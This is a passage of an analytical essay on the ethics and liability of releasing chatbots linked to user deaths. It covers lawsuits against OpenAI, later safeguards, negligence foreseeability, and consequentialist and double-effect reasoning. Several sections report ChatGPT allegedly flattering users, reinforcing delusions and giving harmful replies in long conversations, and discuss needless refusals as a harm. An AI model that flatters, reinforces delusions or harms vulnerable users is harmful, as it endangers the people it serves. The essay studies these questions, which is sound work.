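Some of this has support outside the lawsuits. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. The tests covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a lonely teenager.

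The safety report that OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2024 is better evidence of foresight. In it, OpenAI described early testers whose language suggested they were forming a bond with the model. It also warned that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. OpenAI had therefore publicly identified emotional reliance as a risk a month before Adam began using ChatGPT, though it did not predict suicides in the report.

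OpenAI also overrode an internal warning at least once. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. The company later acknowledged that some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked it. The release came two weeks after Adam's death, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI ignored in 2024, but it makes the plaintiffs' account of the earlier launch somewhat more believable.

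On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This plausibly explains how a chatbot could give Adam good advice many times and terrible advice later. OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had discovered the problem. Internal documents showing that it knew in 2024 would be much stronger evidence against it than anything now public.

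### The other lawsuits and where they stand

Four of the seven suits filed in November 2025 concern people who died, aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in the other three survived and allege psychological harm. On February 3, 2026, a judge joined all seven with the Raine case and four others in one proceeding. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused the twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, and did not address whether the allegations are true.

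One of the twelve suits concerns the death of someone who was not a user. The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate brought it after her son killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had told him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Relatives brought a second suit in federal court over the same deaths, and OpenAI failed to have it halted, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

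In October 2026, lawyers filed another group of suits that they expected to join the California proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam. The case would also suggest that safeguards for users with known problems can miss people who seem well. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering.

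Not every case involves a mental health crisis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

State governments have mostly accused OpenAI of deception. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge in the eight state suits of October 2026 is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The Florida Attorney General's Office makes a similar charge in its June *Complaint* (2026), alleging that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a reliable aid with health and business without disclosing in those advertisements that it can be wrong. Florida also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

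A deception claim can succeed even if a release prevents more deaths than it causes. Users who hear that a product is safe cannot properly decide whether to accept its risks, and parents cannot properly decide for their children. In these cases, the important comparison is between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew.

In October, the nine state suits were proceeding in separate courts. California's attorney general filed another in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). British Columbia had sued in September. All these government cases were still new in December 2026.

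*Garcia v. Character Technologies* has probably gone further than any comparable case. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were right, so the case did not establish what the company knew about the risk or whether it took adequate precautions.

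In April 2026 a woman told a California judge that she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This precaution was easy and obvious because the suspect and the potential victim were both known, but developers don't have that information before a release.

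### How developers explain the trade-off

In January 2026, Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and was now calling it too relaxed. He wrote that serving both fragile users and everyone else was "genuinely hard". He added that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla.

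The reply is an open acknowledgement that some users are at special risk, but it is weaker as a defence. Neither Musk's inconsistency nor deaths in Teslas show that OpenAI has found the right balance or taken enough care.

In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He said the company now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

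Developers also account for the downside of refusing harmless requests in their tests and policies. In its December 2024 safety report for its o1 model, OpenAI scored models both on avoiding unsafe answers and on not refusing harmless requests. The second score is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats excessive caution as a real risk alongside harm. It applies reasoning about statistical harm to single replies, suggesting that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose a reply that works as a policy for all of them. It says some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

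It is reasonable to count needless refusals as a harm, particularly when someone needs medical information. But two percentages side by side can hide how much the errors differ in severity. A wrong reply to a teenager may lead to his death, which is far worse than a novelist losing an hour because he couldn't get help with a dark scene. A developer has to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one death, and neither the exchange with Musk nor the two scores provide an answer.

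### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI added most of its best-known protections after Adam's death. Each depends on something that may be missing in a particular case.

| Date | Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reminders to take a break during long sessions | The user heeding them |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with safety notifications to parents | The family linking its accounts |
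| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models | Software recognising the conversation as sensitive |
| February 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The newer models being safer |
| Announced February 2026 | Trusted contacts, whom OpenAI can notify about an adult user | The user choosing someone in advance |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections | OpenAI knowing or guessing the user's age |

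When OpenAI announced the trusted contacts, it said they were coming "soon." By then, it had already faced protests over withdrawing GPT-4o. It first replaced the model in August 2025, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Users' attachment to GPT-4o worried the company's critics, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the model available.

California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safeguards to prove that a company's earlier ones were negligent, partly because companies might then put off making repairs. The moral question is whether OpenAI could have acted sooner, and the answer depends on the safeguard. Parental controls were ordinary technology long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet OpenAI took almost three years to add them. But it could not have routed conversations to reasoning models at GPT-4o's launch,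 because it released its first such model four months later.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Foreseeability can matter to each of these elements. A harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant does not know who will be hurt. For example, a contractor who leaves an unlit trench in a busy street can foresee that somebody will fall in.

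Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Plaintiffs describe the risk in general terms, while defendants stress the particular chain of events (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A court may find it foreseeable that suicidal people will confide in a chatbot and that bad replies will make some of them worse, but the exact conversation that preceded one death will almost never be foreseeable.

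In a federal suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first claim may well be true even if OpenAI expected that, among hundreds of millions of users, a few would plan attacks. The widow of one victim is also contesting OpenAI's defence that the constitutional right to free speech protects it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

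Legal scholars have mostly favoured the general approach for AI. Abungu cites Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable when they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch, who thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough. Others Abungu discusses think judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

Abungu's own argument concerns autonomous agents, AI systems that act with little or no human supervision. He argues that developers should not benefit from saying that nobody could have predicted how such a system caused an injury, because the unpredictability results from their choice of designs that perform well over designs that people can understand. He wants courts to treat physical injury from malfunction or misuse as foreseeable in general when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care.

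An obvious objection is that almost any injury fits a category that broad, so foreseeability would exclude little. Abungu accepts the need for a limit, and would still have courts examine the facts in detail when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. This seems right for chatbots with a billion users. At that scale some serious harm is foreseeable with almost any design, so the harder question is whether the precautions were reasonable.

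The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. As a rough example, suppose OpenAI had a person spend ten minutes on each of the 1.8 million users a week who might show signs of suicidal planning. That would take 300,000 hours a week, or about 7,500 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $750 million a year.

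Suppose also that preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure US regulators use. The reviewers would then justify their cost by preventing about 58 deaths a year, fewer than one in 1,000 of the deaths implied by Altman's estimate of 1,500 a week. Human review looks well worth the money by this calculation, but it leaves out the loss of privacy and the harm done when a reviewer sends police to someone who was never in danger. It also assumes that reviewers can tell who needs help and know what to do next. OpenAI could test that assumption on a small random share of flagged conversations before hiring thousands of people.

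## Counting expected lives: the consequentialist argument

Learned Hand's test compares the cost of one precaution with the harm it would prevent. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, so they extend this kind of comparison to everything an agent could do. In the classic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, an act is right only if it produces more good, minus the bad, than any other available act.

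Judging acts by their actual results can seem unfair. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes. Many consequentialists therefore judge an act by its expected results, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. On this view, an act is right if no available option has better expected results.

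When a release reaches a billion users, luck has little effect on the overall outcome, but the developer may still fail to foresee the harm. The encyclopedia also describes Bob, who makes his children ill with a rotten hamburger because he wasn't paying attention. He did not foresee the harm but easily could have. A developer that never checks how its chatbot replies to suicidal users is in the same position.

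On this view, a death that a system contributes to counts the same as a death it fails to prevent. If the developer had to choose between releasing version A of the invented example, which saves a net 900 lives a year, and releasing nothing, it would be obliged to release version A.

### Comparing the release with its alternatives

Classic consequentialism requires the best available option, not one that is, in the encyclopedia's words, "merely satisfactory or an improvement over the status quo". A release that saves more people than it kills is therefore permissible only if it is also better than every alternative, including a release with different safeguards.

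| Option | Deaths the system contributes to | Deaths it prevents | Net lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release as planned | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Release with a blunt safeguard | 50 | 900 | 850 |
| Release with a precise safeguard | 50 | 980 | 930 |

Both safeguards halve the harm, preventing 50 deaths, so each is worth adding only if it loses fewer than 50 rescues. The blunt one loses 100, so the developer should reject it. The precise one loses only 20, so the developer must add it unless something better is available. Releasing the system as planned would then be wrong, even though it saves 900 people a year, because 30 more people would die than necessary.

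Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* describes how a safeguard might prevent a chatbot from saving some people. Generic hotline messages can seem dismissive and sometimes make distress worse, and some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a visit from the police. One ChatGPT user wrote that being able to talk openly about feeling suicidal "was integral to me surviving". We can't tell from such testimony how many people a safeguard would prevent a chatbot from saving, but it gives a plausible reason to think there would be some.

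A company trying to minimise lawsuits might choose the blunt safeguard, even though it would lead to 50 more deaths a year. A family can sue over a harmful transcript, but there is little evidence of harm when a chatbot refuses a conversation that would have helped someone.

### The cost of delay

Delaying version A by six months would mean a net 450 fewer lives saved. Suppose the developer used the time to cut the deaths the system contributes to from 100 to 20 a year without reducing the number of people it rescues. The improved system would save a net 80 more lives a year, so it would take about 5.6 years after release to make up for the delay.

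That is a long time for a chatbot, given that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it. The delay would be worthwhile only if later models kept the improvement and the developer would not have made it soon anyway. Releasing immediately and adding the improvement six months later would be better still, if the work could go just as fast after release.

Delay leads to far fewer additional deaths when the release does less good. If the system prevented only 200 deaths a year and contributed to 100, a six-month delay would result in 50 more deaths on net, and the same improvement would offset them in about seven and a half months.

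The case for waiting is also stronger when the developer does not know whether the release will save lives, as is true in practice. Suppose the developer estimates an 80% chance that the system will prevent a net 900 deaths a year and a 20% chance that it will cause a net 2,000. Releasing it immediately would save an expected 320 lives a year, so that is better than not releasing it. But the developer could also give the system to a random half of its intended billion users for six months and compare the two halves.

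At the world's suicide rate, each half would have about 22,500 suicides in that time. If all the deaths at stake were suicides, the half with access would have about 225 fewer in the good case and 500 more in the bad one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 200, so the trial would usually show which case was true, whereas a full release would leave no comparison group. The expected loss from the trial would be 80 lives. Being able to withdraw a harmful system would raise the expected benefit from 320 lives a year to nearly 720, which would make up for that loss in about three months.

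Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *LLMs and mental health*, propose another kind of gradual release, in which a system starts in uses known to be safe and expands into neighbouring ones under continued oversight. A therapy chatbot, for example, might go first to patients with mild anxiety and only later to those with more sensitive conditions. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because a person in crisis can open the same app as everybody else.

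### If a rival would release anyway

So far, the baseline has been a world in which users have no chatbot, but many of them would use a competitor's. Suppose a rival would offer the same billion people a system that contributes to 200 deaths a year and prevents 1,000, for a net 800 lives saved. The developer's own release, which saves a net 900, would then save only 100 more lives a year than the rival's would have.

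A harmful release can also look good when compared with a rival's. Suppose the developer's system would cause a net 100 deaths a year and the rival's a net 150. If the developer's system replaced the rival's, 50 fewer people would die each year than otherwise, but 100 more than if neither company had released anything.

Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons (Glover, 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of his article). The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would do the work if he refused. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that consequentialists have trouble rejecting this excuse because they can condemn an act only when it makes a difference.

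Anthropic uses a more hopeful version of the argument. In its constitution for Claude, it describes powerful AI as coming regardless of what any one company does and concludes that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, according to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026). This could justify a release that is safer than the one it replaces, but it could not justify a release merely because the company making it cares about safety.

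The argument also depends on what the rival would do, since it might release later or reach fewer people. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises a similar shortcut in career choice, where someone who turns down a job compares themselves only with the person who takes it. That person leaves another position, which somebody else fills, and so on. If an AI company stayed out of the market, its engineers and computer chips would also go elsewhere, perhaps to the rival or to medical research.

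The rival's decision may also depend on the developer's. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that people who talk about an AI race use it to justify giving up on coordination, because they presume the other side will never slow down. In the example of two harmful systems, releasing leads to 100 net deaths a year. Holding back leads to 150 if the rival goes ahead and none if it holds back too. Holding back therefore leads to fewer expected deaths if it has more than a one in three chance of persuading the rival to do the same.

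A developer can rarely justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's plans, even when those plans are fixed. Adding the precise safeguard to version A raises net lives saved from 900 to 930, whatever the rival does, as long as users stay. If some users disliked the safeguard and moved to the rival, which saves 800, the gain would shrink, but it would disappear only if more than about 23% of users left.

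Delay also does less harm when a rival exists. If the rival's system would save 800 lives a year while the developer waited, delaying version A by six months would lose 50 lives instead of 450. The improvement would then make up for those losses in about seven and a half months instead of 5.6 years, provided users switched when the better product arrived. A company cannot consistently say both that its release makes little difference because rivals would release anyway and that every month of delay loses many lives.

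### Using some people for others, and who bears the risk

The best-known objection to consequentialism is that it permits using some people for the benefit of others. In a case called Transplant, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man and giving them his organs. If nobody would ever find out, killing him seems to have the best results, yet most people find the idea abominable.

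Some consequentialists accept the conclusion. They say the case is too unrealistic for our intuitions about it to be reliable, and that real surgeons should never do this. Others count a killing as worse than a death that nobody causes. Critics answer that it would still be wrong to kill one person to prevent five murders, so some consequentialists add that each agent should give special weight to killings they would commit themselves.

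A chatbot's release differs from Transplant because the 100 deaths do nothing to save the other 1,000 people. The objection therefore counts against the theory more than against the release. It is stronger against a plan to release a system early and learn from what goes wrong, because the harm to the first victims would then provide information that protects later users.

Giving extra weight to deaths the system contributes to would hardly affect whether version A should be released, since each would have to count as much as ten deaths not prevented before the release looked wrong. But it would greatly affect the choice of safeguards. If each counted more than twice as much as a death not prevented, even the blunt safeguard would be better than releasing the system as planned.

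Another objection is that counting expected lives ignores who bears the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if only the total amount of happiness matters, it makes no difference whose happiness it is. On this view, version B, with its million vulnerable users, is as good as version A.

Consequentialists can partly answer this by looking at the alternatives again. When harm is concentrated in a small group that gains little, protecting that group usually saves lives overall, as excluding the vulnerable users did in version B. They can also adopt prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. But if no such protection were possible, a prioritarian would reject version B only if the vulnerable users' deaths counted roughly ten times as much as other people's. Giving those deaths more weight will not satisfy someone who thinks the million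 have a right not to carry this risk.

### Developers as judges of their own benefits

Companies that profit from a release have a reason to overestimate the lives it saves. If version A prevented 90 deaths instead of 1,000, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, and no developer can yet measure its benefits well enough to rule out an error of that size. Even if ten companies each make an honest but imprecise estimate of the same kind of system, the first to release will tend to be the one whose estimate is too optimistic. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

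Regulators face similar suspicions even though they earn no profit. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that valued reductions in children's risk of death at twice the adult rate, saying that the evidence was thin and that the method created "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits" (Federal Register, 2026).

Most consequentialists have a general reply to worries about bad calculations. They judge acts by whether they produce the best overall result, but they don't expect people to calculate that result before every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with investing: a good investment is one with a high return, but the best way to get one may be to buy an index fund instead of picking stocks. A consequentialist could similarly tell developers to let outsiders estimate the benefits, and to publish the conditions for a release before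 seeing the test results.

### Adding up only comparable claims

The examples so far weigh lives against lives. Most of a chatbot's benefits are much smaller, such as an email written faster. A consequentialist who adds up every benefit has to accept that enough saved minutes could outweigh 100 deaths.

Supporters of limited aggregation reject this. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends adding up only relevant claims, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. As Lazar explains Voorhoeve's test in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, a person would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Nobody has a duty to give up their legs to save a stranger, so a death can be outweighed if enough people would otherwise lose their legs.

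Version A passes this test because its harms and benefits are both measured in deaths. A chatbot that contributed to 100 deaths and whose only benefit was saving people time would fail it, however many users it had.

The difficulty is that people accept tiny risks of death for small benefits all the time. Lazar's example is driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses such judgments to argue that headaches can outweigh a death after all:

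1. One death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, which would lead to five expected deaths.
2. Five million people each running that risk is better than five million people each having a headache for a day.
3. One death is therefore better than five million day-long headaches.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first two steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Lazar accepts that small risks should count for less than certain deaths, but he recognizes that if enough people take them, someone is sure to die. He considers five ways to extend limited aggregation to risk and finds the last the most promising. A release to a billion users combines these risks in a single decision, so it matters a great deal whether one considers each user's 1 in 10 million chance of death or the 100 expected deaths. Contractualists also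 disagree about which to consider.

Limited aggregation can also give different answers depending on how a developer groups its decisions. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that when two choices are combined, the groups that lost each choice separately can win together. A developer might then be right to add each of two safeguards when considering them separately, but wrong to add both as a package. The paper treats this inconsistency as an unavoidable but tolerable feature of such views. This inconsistency would be awkward in practice, since a company could choose the grouping that suited it.

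### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare lives with smaller benefits by valuing both in money. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the method with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for a change expected to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes a less inflammatory term, based on what people would swap for a tiny reduction in risk.

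The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million. At that value, the 100 deaths in version A cost $1.42 billion a year, or $1.42 per user. If the average user got more than $1.42 worth of convenience from the chatbot each year, the release would pass even if it prevented no deaths.

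The same method can also make safeguards harder to justify. The precise safeguard saves 30 more lives a year, worth $426 million, or about 43 cents per user. If users' time is worth $10 an hour, the lost time outweighs this benefit once it averages more than about two and a half minutes per user a year. Someone who counted only lives would require the safeguard however much time it took.

Putting a price on risk is useful only if the comparison includes both costs and benefits. In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits and to consider only the costs to industry, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). A developer would make the same mistake if it measured how many users its safeguards annoy but not how many they protect.

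Even a complete calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. A policy passes the EPA's test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In version B, each vulnerable user faces an added risk of 1 in 10,000, valued at $1,420 a year using the $14.2 million figure. The release could pass the test without any of these users being compensated.

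## Double effect: the four conditions applied to a release

The doctrine of double effect treats a death the agent aimed at differently from one the agent only expected, whereas consequentialists count them the same way. The doctrine sets conditions that an act with a foreseen bad effect must meet.

### From Aquinas to four conditions

Augustine held that a private person may not kill an attacker in self-defence. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, here saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the act takes its moral character from the effect the person intends. People may therefore defend themselves with force that kills, as long as they use no more than they need and do not intend to kill.

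Historians still disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) discusses Vicente Alonso's rival reading, on which Aquinas forbade killing only as an ultimate end. On that reading, someone under attack could choose the attacker's death as a means of survival, which the modern doctrine rules out. Mangan replied that Aquinas also uses "intend" for means, since he writes of officials who intend to kill a criminal for the common good. In *Double-Effect Reasoning* (1998), Kaczor sides with scholars who think the doctrine changed in character between Aquinas and the later Catholic manuals.

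Mangan's own summary of the modern version has become standard. A person may do something that they foresee will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

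These conditions are meant for harms that someone foresees. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) contrasts foreseen harm with "a general awareness of a risk". A firm with 10,000 users has only that awareness, whereas a developer with a billion users foresees deaths, so the doctrine applies more clearly to the larger developer.

### Does a release meet them?

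Offering the public a chatbot is not wrong in itself, so most releases easily meet the first condition. A release that depends on a lie fails it. If a company hides a known danger, as several US states allege OpenAI did, it deceives the public, and the lives the system saves cannot justify that.

A company might try to pass the second condition by describing its act favorably. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended the doctrine, held that people intend what they do under some descriptions and not others. But she called it "an absurd device" to pick one description and disown the rest, as Gould recounts in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*. Gould also discusses a better test from Alison Hills, on which people intend a result if they aim at it, choose their actions by whether those actions contribute to it, and check whether they are succeeding.

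Developers do none of this with users' deaths. If the deaths stopped tomorrow, no part of the company's plan would fail.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have rejected this defence. He held that an agent intends every consequence she foresees as certain or probable, and a developer with a billion users can be almost certain that deaths will result. Michael Bratman's example of a marathon runner suggests why that goes too far. The runner knows that the race will wear down her shoes, but she does not plan to wear them down and would not run extra laps if they survived. Bratman still says that she wears them down intentionally, because she does it knowingly while carrying out her plan. She is therefore responsible for the wear even though she does not intend it, and a developer would likewise be responsible for deaths it foresaw but did not intend.

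The third condition is also easy to meet, because the rescues in the invented example do not depend on the deaths. Even a plan to release early and learn from failures can meet it. Such a plan requires exposing people to the system, but it would succeed if none of them came to harm, because the developer would have learned that the system was safe.

The remaining condition, proportionality, requires a grave enough reason for allowing the harm. Version A seems to meet it, because it prevents ten deaths for each one it contributes to. Nobody knows this ratio for real systems, so a developer that claims to meet the condition is relying on a guess.

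The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites five considerations for this weighing from Cataldo, who writes in the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. Deaths from a release are very bad and highly certain. Their dependence on the release varies, since some users would have died anyway, and the duty to prevent them is presumably strongest for children. A developer can use the list to identify what matters, but still has to judge whether the considerations together justify the release.

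The fourth condition is also weaker than the consequentialist standard. Consequentialists would reject version A as planned because a precise safeguard would save 30 more lives a year. Mangan's conditions do not mention alternatives, so a release can meet all four without that safeguard.

### Walzer's demand that the agent pay

Michael Walzer noticed the same weakness in double effect when he applied it to war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he retells a story by Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who threw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although the shout could have brought armed men up the stairs. At one cellar he called twice, heard nothing, and was about to pull the pin when a young woman answered.

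The four conditions would have permitted Richards to throw his bombs without shouting a warning. He was attacking a legitimate target, civilian deaths were neither his aim nor his means, and over many cellars the military gain might have outweighed them. Walzer thinks this would still have been wrong, so he requires a second intention. The agent must also try to reduce the foreseen harm as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". Attackers owe civilians at least what Walzer calls due care, even when the losses are already proportionate.

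A developer mostly gives up money, time and users. Walzer's requirement covers only the developer's own losses, but safeguards often burden other people too.

Suppose the developer of version A earns $10 billion a year, and a safeguard that interrupts some very long conversations would cost it 2% of that and prevent ten deaths without losing any rescues. The safeguard would cost $20 million per death prevented, which is more than the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life, so it would fail a cost-benefit test. Under Walzer's requirement, the developer would probably still have to adopt it, because the company could easily survive on 98% of its revenue.

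Delay is harder to judge, because some users may die as a result. If nobody else offers a comparable system, the company's willingness to lose a month's income does not settle whether it should wait. If a rival's system would save almost as many people in the meantime, the main loss from waiting is the company's own sales and market position, which Walzer asks agents to give up.

The developer loses revenue when users leave because they dislike a safeguard. It should accept that loss unless so many of them move to a more dangerous chatbot that the safeguard no longer reduces deaths.

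Walzer limits the risk that soldiers must accept to spare civilians. Free French pilots bombing factories in occupied France flew dangerously low to spare the people living nearby. The Free French did not send commandos instead, which would have been safer still for civilians, because such raids had little chance of succeeding repeatedly. Walzer puts the limit roughly at the point where more risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

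Walzer's argument probably doesn't permit a company to stop adding safeguards wherever they threaten the business. His soldiers were risking their lives, and it seems fair to ask for more when the sacrifice is only money. He also assumes that the operation is worth repeating. An army defending its country may have no acceptable way to stop fighting, but a company can withdraw a chatbot whose revenue doesn't cover adequate safeguards.

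Urgency can lower the standard of care. Walzer says that a gas company repairing pipes under his street owes him strict safety precautions, but may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode. A race to launch before a competitor is not an emergency of this kind, but a developer might be justified in relaxing its precautions if it had good evidence that the release would quickly prevent many deaths.

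### When the developer wants the engagement

In the cases so far, the deaths have been unwanted by-products. More troublingly, the families suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to make users dependent. Suppose a developer tunes its chatbot so that lonely people return more often and stay longer, because this raises revenue. Some of them withdraw from their friends, and a few die who would otherwise have lived. The developer wants the long conversations that lead to these deaths, though not the deaths themselves.

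One argument that the deaths are intended is that they are too close to what the developer wants. Philippa Foot's example is a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave as flood water rises behind him. The people trapped inside could blast him out with dynamite, and might say that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought this ridiculous, but it is hard to say exactly why. Jonathan Bennett pressed the difficulty by imagining a terror bomber who needs civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still succeed if they came back to life after the war. Delaney, in *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect*, replies that the bomber still has to make the scene convincing, and he chooses to do it by killing people.

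Neither Foot's point nor Delaney's applies to the engagement case. Blowing a man to pieces just is killing him, but almost everyone who talks to a chatbot for hours survives. The developer also does not produce long conversations by killing people. If closeness were the only test, the deaths would still be side effects.

Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), is more demanding. Quinn calls it direct agency when an agent deliberately involves people in something to serve the agent's purpose and that involvement harms them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. In indirect agency, the agent either has no such plan for the victims or has one that is not what harms them. Bennett's bomber acts directly because he wants civilians to be under his bombs. Quinn thinks direct agency is worse because it treats people as available for the agent's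 purposes. He therefore holds that it needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does the same harm, but not that it is always wrong.

By this test, when a developer seeks engagement that harms users, the harm is not a mere side effect. The developer engages lonely users in long conversations because those conversations are profitable, and some of those users are harmed by them.

A factual error in medical advice seems different. When a chatbot recommends giving water to a baby, which can be fatal, the company gains nothing from the mistake, because a correct answer would have earned it just as much. The parent's use of the chatbot does serve the company's purposes, and the harm would not have happened without that use. But if that were enough for direct agency, almost every accident with a product sold for profit would also count as direct agency.

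Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, found this problem in Quinn's definition. In one example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date, so he gets Sam out of the library by inventing a story about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam in something to serve his own purpose and Sam died as a result, yet Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very feature of the involvement that serves the agent. That would clear Jack, because Sam died from being on that road and Jack needed him only to leave the library. Fischer and colleagues answer that the tighter definition would also excuse Bennett's bomber, who needs his victims only to appear dead.

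The tighter definition may fail as a general theory, but it is useful for sorting the ways a chatbot can harm people:

| Source of the harm | What the developer wants from the user | Is that what does the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a medical question | A question, and preferably a correct answer | No |
| A bad reply after safeguards weaken in a long conversation | A long conversation | Partly, since length makes the bad reply more likely |
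| Isolation caused by hours of daily use | Hours of daily use | Yes |

Many of the most disputed deaths may belong in the middle row. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If a developer knows this and seeks long conversations, it makes the bad replies more likely in pursuit of its own ends, although the replies themselves don't serve those ends.

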